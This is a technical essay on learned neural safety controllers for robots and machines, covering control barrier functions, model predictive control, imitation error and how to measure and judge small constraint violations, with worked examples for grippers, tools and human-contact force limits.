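# Small Constraint Violations and Approximation Error in Learned Safety Controllers

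## Safe sets, expert controllers and their learned imitations

A safety controller is a program that commands a machine while keeping it within limits, such as a top speed for a robot arm, a maximum force for a gripper, or a range of concentrations for a chemical reactor. Control engineers have designs that are mathematically guaranteed to respect these limits. Many of these designs need more computing time than the machine allows, or measurements it does not have, so engineers train a neural network to copy the design's commands and run the network instead. The network copies the commands closely but not exactly. Some of the differences do not affect safety, while others push the machine slightly past a limit.

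A robot tool that moves in a straight line toward a fixture, which it must not touch, has nearly every part of the problem in it. Two numbers describe the tool at any moment: the gap s that remains, and the speed v at which the gap is closing. Together they are its state, the list of variables that, as Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), in *The Safety Filter*, define it, suffices to characterize and predict a system's behavior. The controller sends one command, the input u, which here is an acceleration toward the fixture (negative when the tool brakes). The motors can brake at no more than a = 2 m/s². The dynamics are the rule that turns state and input into motion:

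ds/dt = −v, dv/dt = u

Real dynamics also include a disturbance, a term for wind, motor wear and other modeling errors. The tool has one constraint. Its engineers draw a line 5 mm in front of the fixture, measure s from that line, and require s ≥ 0.

### Why obeying the limit now is not enough

Suppose the tool approaches at 0.4 m/s. Under full braking it travels v²/(2a) = 0.16/4 = 0.04 m, or 40 mm, before it stops. If the gap to the line is 30 mm, the tool satisfies its constraint but will still hit the fixture. Even with full braking, it reaches the line at 0.2 m/s and needs another 10 mm to stop, but the fixture is only 5 mm away. Hsu and colleagues describe a drone that has not yet collided but is flying at an obstacle too fast to avoid it. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats the same point as fundamental to safety-critical control, describing present actions that break no constraint but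 still lead to states where failure is unavoidable.

The states with s ≥ 0 are therefore the wrong set to protect. The right one also leaves room to brake. For a tool moving toward the fixture, define

h(x) = s − v²/(2a)

and let the safe set be all states with h(x) ≥ 0. At 0.4 m/s and 30 mm, h is −10 mm, so that state lies outside. A set is forward invariant if a system that starts in it never leaves it. Whether a set has this property depends on the controller, and a set is useful as a safe set only if some controller within the motor limits can make it forward invariant. Full braking does this for the tool, because along a full stop the gap and the braking distance shrink by the same amount and h stays constant.

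Cars have the same difficulty. In *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) simulated a car that had to stay at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. Their first controller kept this distance but exceeded the usual comfort limits on acceleration and braking because it did not bound the wheel force. They then built safe sets that accounted for limited braking. To keep a car in its lane, they used the expression above almost unchanged: the sideways distance left, minus sideways speed squared over twice the maximum sideways acceleration.

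It is easy to find a safe set but hard to find the largest one. The states in which the tool stands still form a safe set, but Hsu and colleagues remark that customers may return a robot that stays safe by doing nothing. The general method for finding the largest set computes a value for every point on a grid of states. The amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, and Hsu and colleagues put the practical limit at about six variables. An arm with six joints has twelve, a position and a speed for each joint. The experts that engineers use therefore either rely on a smaller safe set or check safety over a short period into the future.

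### An expert that plans ahead

Model predictive control (MPC) takes the second route. At every time step it does the following:

1. It reads the current state.
2. It searches over sequences of N future inputs. For each candidate, the dynamics predict the N states that would follow, and a cost function scores them, typically by distance from the target and by effort.
3. It rejects any sequence in which a predicted state or input breaks a constraint, or in which the last state falls outside a terminal region, a set of states from which a simple backup controller can keep the system safe. From the rest it picks the cheapest it can find.
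4. It sends the first input of that sequence to the machine, and at the next time step it starts again from the new state.

Without a terminal region, the controller can brake too late to keep the tool from crossing the line. Suppose the controller runs every 10 ms and looks 10 steps, or 0.1 s, ahead. At 0.4 m/s with a gap of 50 mm, a plan to continue at the same speed ends 10 mm short of the line, so it breaks no constraint. Three steps later the gap is 38 mm. A plan that brakes very lightly still satisfies every constraint for the next 0.1 s, but the tool now needs 40 mm to stop. Requiring the plan to end at rest, or in a state with h ≥ 0, forces the optimizer to begin braking in time.

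### An expert that corrects a command

The other usual expert is a safety filter, which takes a command from an ordinary controller that may not account for safety and changes it only when necessary. The most common version uses a control barrier function (CBF), a function like h above that is non-negative inside the safe set, with a condition on how fast it may decrease.

The condition grew out of a theorem that Nagumo proved in the 1940s. For a smooth h whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary, the safe set is forward invariant exactly when dh/dt ≥ 0 at every boundary point. In words, a system standing on the edge must not be moving outward. That leaves the interior free, which is awkward for a controller, since it may do as it likes until the edge and then has to react all at once. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the modern form, which applies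 throughout the set. For dynamics dx/dt = f(x) + g(x)u, the input must satisfy

∇h(x)·f(x) + ∇h(x)·g(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

The first term is the rate at which h would change through drift alone, with zero input, and the second is the change due to the command. Their sum is dh/dt. On the right, α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0, often a positive constant times h, and it limits how fast h may fall. Far inside the set h may fall quickly, but at the edge it may not fall at all, which is Nagumo's condition. With α(h) = 5h (per second), h can shrink no faster than e^(−5t), so a reserve of 20 mm is still at least about 7.4 mm after 0.2 s.

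The filter then solves a quadratic program, an optimization with a squared cost and linear constraints:

minimize ½‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to the condition above

It looks for the command nearest to the proposed one that satisfies the condition. If the proposed command already does, the filter passes it through. For the tool the drift term is −v and the command's contribution is −(v/a)u, so the condition becomes u ≤ a(5h/v − 1). Here is what the filter does at 0.4 m/s when the ordinary controller keeps asking for +0.5 m/s²:

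| Gap s (mm) | h (mm) | Largest input allowed (m/s²) | Command sent (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 160 | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| 100 | 60 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 60 | 20 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| 40 | 0 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The filter brakes gently at 100 mm and fully only at the edge.

Finding h takes most of the work. The gap s alone is not suitable because its rate of change, −v, does not contain u, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Ames and colleagues describe one method in the 2019 overview, in which the designer picks an evasive maneuver, predicts how the system would move under it, and defines h as the smallest clearance along the way. With full braking as the maneuver, this gives s − v²/(2a) for the tool. For complicated machines the method requires simulation, and Hsu and colleagues consider finding valid barrier functions an open research problem.

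The condition can also correct small violations. Outside the safe set, h is negative and the right-hand side of the condition is positive, so any input that satisfies the condition drives the system back in. Ames and colleagues describe this as a practical benefit when noise or modeling errors push a system out. But recovery requires an input that can increase h, and our tool has none. Full braking only holds h constant, so once h is negative the tool cannot recover before it stops. If its engineers had computed h with a braking limit of 1.5 m/s² instead of the real 2 m/s², full braking at 0.4 m/s would raise h by about 130 mm per second.

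### Why engineers replace the expert

The main reason to replace MPC with a learned imitation is computing time. Hertneck, Köhler and colleagues (2018) note in *Learning an Approximate Model Predictive Controller with Guarantees* that the optimization can become intractable when it has many variables or when the machine needs commands at a high rate. They wanted a controller with a short, predictable running time on cheap hardware. For linear systems, engineers can compute the whole control law in advance, as a list of regions of the state space with a simple formula in each. In the worst case, the number of regions grows exponentially with the number of constraints, which itself grows with the length of the plan.

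A neural network of fixed size does the same amount of arithmetic in every state. In *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026) timed MPC and its neural approximation for a simulated chemical reactor, on one thread of a laptop processor and over 16,000 evaluations each. MPC took 20.73 ms on average and the network 0.59 ms. A real-time system must allow for the slowest evaluation, which took 85.79 ms for MPC and 1.85 ms for the network. Both were fast enough for the reactor, which needed a new command only every 30 seconds, but an optimization of that size would be too slow for a tool that needs one every 10 ms.

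Saving computation time is a weaker reason for replacing a CBF filter. With a single barrier condition and no input limits, its quadratic program has a closed-form solution. The filter does need the state, though. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, lists among a filter's requirements fresh state estimates with justified uncertainty bounds, available corrective actions, and a fallback for when the optimization fails. Freshness matters even for the simple tool, which moves 8 mm during a 20 ms delay at 0.4 m/s.

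Some machines never measure the state. A camera on the tool, for example, provides only images, which the filter can't use. *End-to-End Imitation Learning with Safety Guarantees using Control Barrier Functions* (Cosner, Yue and Ames, 2022) studies this case in simulation, with an inverted pendulum and a car on a track. The expert, a more cautious variant of the filter above, knew the true state. The network that replaced it received an image of the pendulum together with its speed or, for the car, only the view from the driver's seat. The expert's state information is therefore needed only during training, when a simulator can supply it.

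### Copying the commands

The simplest way to train the replacement is behavior cloning. Engineers collect N states x₁, …, x_N, record what the sensors report in each, c(x_i), and record the expert's command, k(x_i). They then adjust the network's parameters θ to make

(1/N) Σ L(k_θ(c(x_i)), k(x_i))

as small as possible, where k_θ is the network and the loss L measures how far apart two commands are, for instance by their squared difference. When the network reads the state directly, c(x) is just x. The sum is an average over recorded states. A small value does not rule out a large miss in one of them, and it does not directly measure the error in the states between them.

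The approximation error in a state is the expert's command minus the network's:

e(x) = k(x) − k_θ(c(x))

Approximation error is the difference between the expert's command and the network's, in the units of the command. If the expert would brake at 1.5 m/s² and the network brakes at 1.4, the error has size 0.1 m/s², regardless of where the system ends up. The distance between the two resulting paths is a separate quantity and a poor guide to safety. Cosner and colleagues found that their networks followed visibly different paths from the expert's and still stayed inside the safe set. They also warn that a small deviation from a safe controller can be enough to leave the safe set.

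Drawing conclusions about unrecorded states requires knowing how abruptly commands can change from one state to the next. A Lipschitz constant gives this limit as the largest ratio of the change in a function's output to the change in its input. A controller with constant L therefore satisfies ‖k(x) − k(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖ for all states x and y in the region considered. In the table above, the command changes by 1.0 m/s² between gaps of 60 and 100 mm, a ratio of 25 per second squared, so at that speed two gaps 4 mm apart get commands at most 0.1 m/s² apart. The constant depends on the region, because at a tenth of the speed the same filter's command changes ten times as steeply where it intervenes. Dynamics also have Lipschitz constants, which limit how far a wrong command can move the next state. An error of 0.1 m/s² lasting one 10 ms step changes the tool's speed by 1 mm/s.

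An error in one step is harmless, but errors over many steps may not cancel. At the edge of its safe set, the tool is 40 mm from the line and moving at 0.4 m/s, and the expert brakes at the full 2.0 m/s². A network that brakes at a constant 1.9 m/s² stops after 42.1 mm, about 2 mm over the line and 3 mm short of the fixture. At 1.7 m/s² it would need 47 mm to stop, so it hits the fixture at roughly 0.08 m/s. Worn brakes would have the same effect, which is why Alsmeier and colleagues, like Hertneck's group before them, treat imitation error as another disturbance on the input. If the expert had aimed to stop 3 mm before the line, the network that brakes at 1.9 m/s² would not have crossed it. Before such a network can run a machine, we need to establish which violations its users can tolerate and which errors cause no violations.

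## What makes a constraint violation small

Suppose a gripper presses parts together and must not exceed 50 N. Its engineers test two learned controllers for 1,000 cycles each. Controller A exceeds the limit by 1 N in 300 cycles, and controller B exceeds it by 200 N in one cycle. Either controller's violations could be called small, A's because each is slight and B's because there is only one. Which controller meets a safety requirement depends on what the requirement limits, such as the size or frequency of violations.

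### Depth, duration, frequency and total

Write the constraint as c(x, u) ≤ 0. For the gripper c = F − 50, where F is the force in newtons. A run, here one cycle, consists of time steps of length Δt, and the excess at step t is

v_t = max(0, c(x_t, u_t))

It is zero whenever the system respects the limit. The usual measures all derive from it:

| Quantity | Formula | Requirement that limits it |
|---|---|---|
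| Depth of a run | D = max over t of v_t | Hard constraint with an allowance, c ≤ ε |
| Duration | Δt × (number of steps with v_t > 0) | Cap on time over the limit, in every run or on average |
| Share of runs | (test runs with D > 0) / (all test runs) | None directly; it estimates the probability per run |
| Probability per run | p = P(D > 0) | Chance constraint, p ≤ δ |
| Probability per hour | 1 − (1 − p)^n, for n independent runs per hour | Chance constraint over an hour |
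| Expected total | E[Σ v_t Δt] | Expected-cost limit |

Soft constraints, which put a price on the excess, can act on depth, duration or total, depending on how the designer sets the price.

The share of test runs with a violation is only an estimate of the controller's probability of violation. B's share is 0.1%, but one violation in 1,000 cycles is compatible with a probability from about 0.0025% to 0.56% (a 95% confidence interval). The probability also depends on the time unit. If a cycle takes 12 seconds, the gripper completes 300 an hour, and a probability of 0.1% per cycle becomes 26% per hour and 91% per eight-hour shift.

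### Hard constraints and chance constraints

A hard constraint requires c ≤ 0 at every step of every run, so every quantity in the table must be zero. Both grippers fail this test. With an allowance of 5 N, gripper A passes but gripper B still fails.

A promise about every run requires strong assumptions. Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr (2024), in *POLICEd RL*, train robot controllers to satisfy a hard constraint at all times, and they assume that the robot's motion contains no randomness. If a random disturbance can be arbitrarily large, no controller can keep such a promise, and engineers cap the probability of violation instead:

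P(c(x_t, u_t) ≤ 0 at every step of the run) ≥ 1 − δ

With δ = 1%, B passes on its test record and A fails. The formula doesn't account for the depth of a violation, so B would still pass if its one violation had been 2,000 N.

Some chance constraints apply to each time step separately, and these are much weaker than a constraint on the whole cycle. In a cycle of 1,000 steps, each allowed a 0.1% probability of violating the limit, the probability of at least one violation is 63% if the steps are independent. It could be as low as 0.1% if all the violations fall in the same few cycles.

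### Limits on the average

Reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to collect reward, usually limits an average. The standard model is the constrained Markov decision process. At each step the controller receives a reward and incurs a cost, and its designer requires

E[Σ γ^t · cost(x_t, u_t)] ≤ d

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and values below 1 give later steps less weight. The cost may be the excess v_t, or 1 for every step over the limit, in which case the sum (with γ = 1) counts unsafe steps. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this formulation's popularity to cost and reward having the same structure, which lets a designer add them together and use familiar algorithms.

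For the grippers, let each cycle count as one step, with its peak excess as the cost, and set γ = 1. The results over the 1,000 cycles are:

| Measure | Controller A | Controller B |
|---|---|---|
| Greatest excess | 1 N | 200 N |
| Share of cycles over the limit | 30% | 0.1% |
| Mean peak excess | 0.3 N | 0.2 N |
| Mean of squared peak excess | 0.3 N² | 40 N² |
| Mean peak excess in the worst 1% of cycles | 1 N | 20 N |

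B meets an expected-excess limit of 0.25 N and A does not. B also violates the constraint less often. A is much better, but only on measures that give extra weight to deep violations.

The limit of 0.25 N restricts deep violations a little. By Markov's inequality, the probability of an excess of at least 200 N is at most 0.25/200, or one cycle in 800. B's rate of one in 1,000 is just within this bound. B's measured mean is also unreliable because it rests on a single event. If B's true rate is one such violation per 1,000 cycles, a 1,000-cycle test has about a 37% chance of containing none, which gives a mean excess of zero, and about a 26% chance of containing two or more, which gives a mean of at least 0.4 N and a rejection. A's mean would hardly change between tests.

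*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) isolates the effect in a toy problem. At each step the controller either continues, which adds one unit of reward and one unit of damage, or stops. Under a limit on expected damage, the best controller continues with a fixed probability. If the limit is 5 units, that probability is 5/6, so one run in six has no damage, about a third have more than 5 units, and about one in 46 has more than 20. If damage must instead stay at or below 5 units with probability one, the best controller incurs exactly 5 units in every run, the same average as under the expected limit.

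The two kinds of limit are related in one direction. Wachi and colleagues use Boole's inequality to show that

P(any unsafe step in a run) ≤ E[number of unsafe steps in a run]

so a cap of 0.01 on the expected number of unsafe steps also caps the probability of any violation at 1%. The reverse fails. A controller that violates its limit in one run out of 100, for 500 steps, has a 1% probability of violation and an expected count of 5. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, make the same point, that a suitable cost can imply a probability limit but the two are not equivalent. Their training method, which they tried on a humanoid robot and a small drone, therefore lets the designer constrain any function of the whole run. Peak excess would qualify, as would an indicator of any collision. Cao and Borrelli (2025), in *Constrained Policy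 Optimization via Sampling-Based Weight-Space Projection*, likewise remark that methods built on expected cost can reduce violations on average but typically lack guarantees for individual trajectories.

### Soft constraints and exact penalties

Model predictive control (MPC) meets a practical difficulty with hard constraints. Wu and Braatz (2024), in *An Execution-time-certified QP Algorithm for ℓ1 penalty-based Soft-constrained MPC*, describe what happens when a disturbance or a modeling error pushes the system to a state from which no plan satisfies every constraint: the optimizer returns no command at all. The usual remedy is a slack variable ξ_t, a number that records by how much the plan exceeds a limit, with a price on it:

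minimize J + ρ Σ ξ_t subject to c(x_t, u_t) ≤ ξ_t and ξ_t ≥ 0

J is the ordinary cost of the plan and ρ is the penalty weight. A plan now always exists, but if the motor's physical limits are soft as well, the machine may be unable to carry it out. Wu and Braatz soften every limit and give the physical ones larger penalty weights, so that a plan exceeds the state limits before the physical ones.

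One might expect that a controller with priced violations would always buy a few. Whether it does depends on the shape of the price. Suppose the gripper would do its task best at 60 N, so that J = ½(F − 60)², and the limit is still 50 N. The optimizer then picks these violations:

| Penalty weight | Excess with linear penalty, weight × ξ | Excess with quadratic penalty, ½ × weight × ξ² |
|---|---|---|
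| 4 | 6 N | 2 N |
| 9 | 1 N | 1 N |
| 11 | 0 | 0.83 N |
| 99 | 0 | 0.1 N |

At the 50 N limit, J falls at a rate of 10 per newton of additional force. A linear penalty with a weight above 10 rises faster than J falls as soon as the force exceeds the limit, so the optimizer stays at the limit. A quadratic penalty rises more slowly than J falls when the excess is very small, so the optimizer always exceeds the limit by some amount. This excess approaches zero only as the weight goes to infinity.

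The rate of 10 is the constraint's Lagrange multiplier, the rate at which the best achievable cost falls as the limit is loosened. Jerez, Goulart and colleagues (2013), in *Embedded Online Optimization for Model Predictive Control at Megahertz Rates*, state the general theorem for convex problems, under standard conditions that guarantee the multipliers exist. If the linear weight is greater than the largest multiplier, the penalty is called exact, meaning that the softened problem has the same solutions as the hard one whenever the hard one has any.

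The weight is hard to choose because the multiplier changes with the state. If a different part makes 80 N the best force, the multiplier at the limit becomes 30, and a weight of 12, which was exact before, now allows an excess of 18 N. The weight must therefore exceed the largest multiplier over all states from which the hard problem has a solution. Jerez and colleagues say that designers generally do not know this number and tune the weight instead. Kerrigan and Maciejowski (2000), in *Soft Constraints and Exact Penalty Functions in Model Predictive Control*, showed how to compute a sufficient weight by solving a series of linear programs, a method that Wu and Braatz consider complicated.

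*From Self-Play RL to Constrained Control* (Hartmann and Naghizadeh, 2026) presents a simpler method for a driving network that ends in an MPC layer. The network chooses the weight of each term in the driving objective, but the weights must add up to a fixed sum. This keeps the multipliers bounded, so in practice a single fixed penalty on leaving the road or touching another car stays larger than the multipliers.

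A very large weight can also cause problems. *An Exterior/Interior-point Approach to Infeasibility in Model Predictive Control* gives an example in which a large linear term may do harm, and *A model predictive control framework with robust stability guarantees under unbounded disturbances* (2022) notes that a large penalty can weaken the stability guarantees of existing soft-constrained designs.

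Exactness also doesn't determine which violation the controller chooses when some violation is unavoidable. Suppose a disturbance leaves the gripper with two options, exceeding its limit by 8 N for two steps or by 3 N for ten. A linear penalty summed over the steps is 16 for the first option and 30 for the second, so the controller chooses the short, deep violation. With a penalty on the peak, or on the sum of squares (128 against 90), it chooses the long, shallow one. The same choice arises between violations of different limits. *Friction-Adaptive Stochastic Nonlinear Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) uses one slack variable for all the soft constraints at a time step, which penalizes only the worst violation at that step and keeps the optimization small.

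An exact penalty applies to the optimizer's solution, not to the output of a network that imitates the optimizer. In the example above, the exact solution is 50 N, which is the limit. If the network's command is 0.5 N too high, the gripper exceeds the limit by 0.5 N, regardless of the expert's penalty weight.

*Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proves a similar result in reinforcement learning, for controllers that maximize reward minus a fixed penalty for failure. Suppose a system that can no longer avoid failure always fails within time T_f. Then any sufficiently large finite penalty makes every optimal controller safe from every state where safety is still possible. The required penalty grows roughly as e^(T_f/τ), where τ is the time scale on which the controller discounts the future. At T_f = 5τ, this factor is about 148. The theorem concerns optimal controllers,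 and the paper does not address approximation error.

The result fails if the designer allows even a little risk. In one example, a system can stay in a safe state for no reward, or leave it for a reward of 1 and then fail. The designer's risk limit allows it to leave with probability 10%. With a penalty below 10, the best controller always leaves, and with a penalty above 10, it never does. At exactly 10, every probability of leaving scores the same, so no penalty singles out the controller the designer wanted.

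### Three levels of safety

Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Learning in Robotics*, a survey of control theory and reinforcement learning, sort these requirements by the strength of the promise:

- **Level III, guaranteed:** the system satisfies c ≤ 0 at all times.
- **Level II, probabilistic:** at each time, the system satisfies c ≤ 0 with at least a stated probability.
- **Level I, encouraged:** the system pays a penalty for slack, or keeps its expected total cost below a threshold.

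A single controller can combine constraints of different levels, typically hard limits on its inputs and soft limits on its state. Bouvier and colleagues use the same levels and classify methods based on constrained Markov decision processes as soft.

The levels do not rank controllers by harm. Level II sets no minimum probability, so a controller that breaks its limit 40% of the time can be at Level II. An exact penalty belongs to Level I even though it allows only unavoidable violations when the model is correct. The level also depends on the limit. If A's engineers could prove that A never exceeds 50 N by more than 1 N, A would be at Level III for a limit of 51 N. Whether 51 N is a reasonable limit depends on the part and on who is near the gripper, and the formulas above include neither.

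### Violations that the measures misjudge

Duration and total excess can both understate a brief violation that does permanent damage. Suppose B's 200 N excess lasts 10 ms and cracks a housing, for a total of 2 newton-seconds. If the gripper instead presses 1 N too hard for three seconds, the total is 3 newton-seconds, so the violation that cracked the housing is milder by both measures. Massiani and colleagues avoid this by making failure permanent, so that a system that enters the failure set never returns to normal operation. The equivalent in a count of unsafe steps is to treat every step after the crack as unsafe.

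The damage can also become inevitable before the system breaks any limit. When the robot tool described earlier was 30 mm from its line but already moving too fast to stop before the fixture, every measure computed from the gap was still zero. The tool had already left the largest safe set, which Massiani and colleagues call the viability kernel. To count that event, an engineer has to measure departures from the safe set as well as the gap.

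A shallow violation can have a large total if it lasts long enough. If a gripper holds a part at 51 N for eight hours, the violation has a depth of 1 N and a total of 28,800 newton-seconds, 14,400 times the total for the cracked housing. Depth is probably the better guide for a rigid steel part, but the total would be better for a limit on heat or chemical exposure, where harm accumulates.

Discounting can make long or late violations look small. With γ = 0.99 per 10 ms step, a constant excess of 1 N has a discounted sum of 100 if it lasts all day and 99.3 if it stops after five seconds. A 200 N excess that lasts one step and occurs ten seconds into the run adds less than 0.01. Wachi and colleagues' inequality between the probability of a violation and the expected number of violations also holds only without discounting. If violations may last long or come late, the designer needs an undiscounted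 total or a cap on time over the limit in each run.

A value of the barrier function h just below zero, such as −0.01, does not necessarily mean a small violation. The functions h and 100h describe the same safe set and, with the linear condition given earlier, produce the same safety filter, so the same state can have the value −0.01 or −1. Even with a fixed formula, the same value can correspond to different depths inside an obstacle. A common choice for a round obstacle of radius r is the squared distance from its center minus r², measured in square meters. With this formula, a value of −0.01 places the robot 5 mm inside an obstacle of radius 1 m, but at the center of an obstacle of radius 10 cm.

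The physical quantity is the distance from the state x to the safe set S, which Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, define as

|x|_S = inf ‖x − y‖ over all y in S

or the length of the shortest step back to safety. A Lipschitz constant L for h gives |x|_S ≥ |h(x)|/L. This shows only that the violation is at least a certain depth. To show that it is shallow, engineers need a bound in the other direction: if |h| grows by at least m for every unit of distance from the safe set, then |x|_S ≤ |h(x)|/m. The round obstacle has no useful m near its center, where the function is flat.

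A state also combines quantities with different units. For the tool, h = −0.01 m at 0.4 m/s means that the gap is 10 mm too short for the speed, or equivalently that the speed is 0.054 m/s too high for the gap. To express the violation as a single distance in state space, we must decide how many millimeters count as much as one meter per second.

Wabersich and Zeilinger designed their barrier function for recovery after a violation. It is zero inside the safe set and positive outside, and its value is the smallest weighted sum of slack variables that any plan can achieve. If the slacks are in meters and the weights are 1, a value of 0.01 can mean one planned step 10 mm over the limit or ten steps 1 mm over. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the grid method for computing the largest safe set, gives a value that is easier to interpret. Massiani and colleagues describe it as the signed distance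 to the failure set at the system's closest approach under the best possible control. The tool's h = s − v²/(2a) is a value of this kind if failure means crossing the line. At h = −0.01 m, the tool will overrun the line by 10 mm even under full braking.

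## When a slight violation is acceptable on robots and assembly lines

Whether a gripper may press at 51 N instead of 50 N depends on what happens at higher forces. If the part cracks at 80 N, the extra newton is harmless. If it cracks at 50.5 N, the extra newton ruins it. The case for tolerating small violations relies on engineers having set the limit some distance short of the point of harm, and that distance is the margin. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

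1. The enforced limit lies short of the point where harm begins, by a known margin.
2. The deepest violation is smaller than that margin.
3. The system returns to within its limit, and violations do not build up.
4. Sensor error, delay and wear have not already used the margin.
5. The remaining risk is acceptable to the people exposed to it.

### Where the argument can fail

Engineers often know a limit exactly but not how much margin it leaves before harm, and contact between robots and people is a well-documented case. ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), limits the force and pressure that a robot may apply to each part of the body. DGUV's *Collaborative robot systems* (2017), a guide from the German social accident insurers, reproduces these limits and explains their origin. For the pressure limits, researchers pressed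 on 100 volunteers until the sensation turned into pain. Each limit is the third quartile of the results, so about three quarters of the recorded pain thresholds were at or below it, and most volunteers had no margin before pain. The force limits come from a review of 180 publications and are meant to stay below the lowest grade on a standard injury scale.

DGUV's guide considers the force limits sufficiently conservative. A later DGUV research report objects that the existing limits rest on a literature survey and were never verified in experiments with people. That objection is fair for the force limits, but *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions* traces the pressure limits to the 100 volunteers. It adds that the pressure limits hold only when a semi-sharp part of the robot clamps the body. ISO began work on a successor in June 2025, according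 to *Collaborative Safety*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. Until better data exist, a cautious engineer can rely only on the part of a margin that measurements support. If they support none of it, the engineer has to treat the limit as the point of harm.

The largest violation seen in a test may also be much smaller than the largest one possible. A shorter test of gripper B, for example, could easily have missed its one 200 N violation. A proven bound on the network's error would establish how large a violation could get, and so would a physical limit in the hardware. Robotiq, a gripper manufacturer, closed one of its grippers on a force sensor at maximum speed and force, with no safety functions enabled. The sustained force stayed below 140 N, the limit for a clamped hand. If that test covered the worst case, a learned controller could not make the gripper squeeze a hand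 harder than the limit, however wrong its commands. Robotiq warns that the result holds only for the standard fingers, because a different shape or material could change it.

Violations build up when a controller keeps pushing. In *Design of Adaptive Compliance Controllers for Safe Robotic Assembly*, Jha, Romeres and colleagues (2022) describe the usual compliant controller, which acts like a spring between the arm and its target position. If a peg catches on the rim of a hole while the target keeps advancing, the force grows in proportion to the advance. One of their own controllers slows the target as the force f approaches a chosen level f_sat. It multiplies each advance by 1 − α, where

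α = 1/(1 + exp(−K_a(f − f_sat)))

and K_a sets how sharply the slowdown begins. They prove that the change in force from one step to the next becomes arbitrarily small. This is weaker than a limit on the force, because ever smaller increases can still add up. If a full advance would add 1 N and K_a is 1 per newton, the formula puts the force about 7 N above f_sat after 1,000 steps and 14 N above it after a million. That hardly matters in an attempt that lasts a few seconds, but it could if the arm stayed jammed for hours.

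Bringing a machine back within its limit doesn't repair any damage the violation caused. A scratch remains, and metal fatigue grows with every load cycle. Engineers can treat accumulated damage as another state variable with its own limit, for instance by replacing a part after a fixed number of overloads.

The premise about sensor error, delay and wear is most likely to fail when several teams rely on the same margin. The robot tool in the earlier example had 5 mm between its line and the fixture. Suppose the network brakes at 1.9 m/s² instead of 2.0 m/s², which adds 2.1 mm to the stopping distance. The sensor reads the gap 1 mm too long, and the brake responds 5 ms late, which adds another 2 mm at 0.4 m/s. Each error is less than half the margin, but together they total 5.1 mm, so the tool hits the fixture. Random errors are often unlikely to reach their worst values at the same time, but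 a worn brake is weak in every cycle. DGUV's guide lists wear of joints and brakes among the reasons why contact forces change during a robot's life, and calls for yearly inspections.

The people at risk seldom set the limit on acceptable risk. The manufacturer assesses the risk, and a worker beside the robot may have little choice about standing there. Workers do have some influence through representatives, since ISO names trade unions among the groups that could take part in drafting its robot standard. But their acceptance covers only the setting they negotiated, so factory workers' acceptance of a squeeze does not make it acceptable for a child in a shop. ISO 10218-2, the current ISO standard for industrial robot applications, excludes places open to the public and was written with working adults in mind (ISO, 2025).

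### One overshoot, three obstacles

Suppose a robot arm is supposed to lower a tool to the surface of an object. It stops 2 mm too low, holds for a second, and withdraws.

Suppose the tool presses 2 mm into a foam pad that is 30 mm thick, resists with 1 N per millimeter, and recovers from any compression up to 15 mm. The tool applies 2 N and leaves no mark, and even a few millimeters of sensor error would leave most of the 15 mm margin. Nobody is at risk, so the violation is acceptable, although a pad pressed this way a million times may eventually flatten.

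A glass vial hardly yields. Suppose the vial, tool and arm together give way by 1 mm for every 300 N, and the glass cracks at 200 N. The vial then breaks after 0.67 mm, a third of the 2 mm overshoot, and withdrawing the tool afterward does not help. The engineers can prevent this without changing the controller by placing the constraint boundary 3 mm above the glass, so that the same overshoot ends 1 mm short of it.

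For a worker's hand, DGUV's guide supplies actual numbers. Engineers who test a robot let it press on a measuring device whose spring imitates the stiffness of the body part. For the hand the spring has a stiffness of 75 N/mm. If the spring takes up the whole 2 mm overshoot, the force is 150 N, just over the limit of 140 N for a hand that is trapped between the tool and a table. The same calculation for five body regions gives:

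| Body region | Limit when clamped (N) | Spring (N/mm) | Depth at the limit (mm) | Force at 2 mm (N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 | 75 | 0.9 | 150 |
| Hand and fingers | 140 | 75 | 1.9 | 150 |
| Lower arm and wrist | 160 | 40 | 4.0 | 80 |
| Chest | 140 | 25 | 5.6 | 50 |
| Back and shoulders | 210 | 35 | 6.0 | 70 |

The last two columns assume a stiff arm that travels the full distance, and they leave out the damping material that the guide combines with the springs. A soft layer would take up part of the travel, so the measured force would be somewhat lower. When the robot bumps into a hand that is free to move away, the guide allows twice the force it allows on a clamped hand, so 150 N would be within the limit. The guide allows no such increase for the face, and it requires a layout that generally rules out contact with the head.

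The contact must also meet a pressure limit, which is 190 N/cm² for the back of the weaker hand. With a square tip 8 mm wide, 150 N gives an average pressure of 234 N/cm², and the pressure at the edges would be higher. Rounding and enlarging the tip would lower the pressure, but the calculated force would still be 10 N over the force limit.

The 10 N overshoot, to 150 N, may do no harm, because the force limit supposedly lies below the onset of injury. But the size of that margin is unknown, and the worker did not agree to test it. According to *A Statistical Model*, the standard requires designers to treat any unintended contact as a hazard and does not allow even slight injuries. The argument's first premise therefore fails for the hand, although the overshoot was the same as for the foam.

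### Contact force in peg insertion and gear meshing

Assembly robots can't avoid contact, because their task is to push parts together. Jha, Romeres and colleagues note in *Imitation and Supervised Learning of Compliance for Robotic Assembly* (2021) that camera estimates of a hole's position are typically off by several millimeters, while insertion often tolerates an error of less than one. A peg will therefore sometimes land on the rim of the hole. If the arm keeps pushing toward its target position, it damages itself or the parts, or shuts down with a fault. A position error of this size is acceptable only if something else limits the force.

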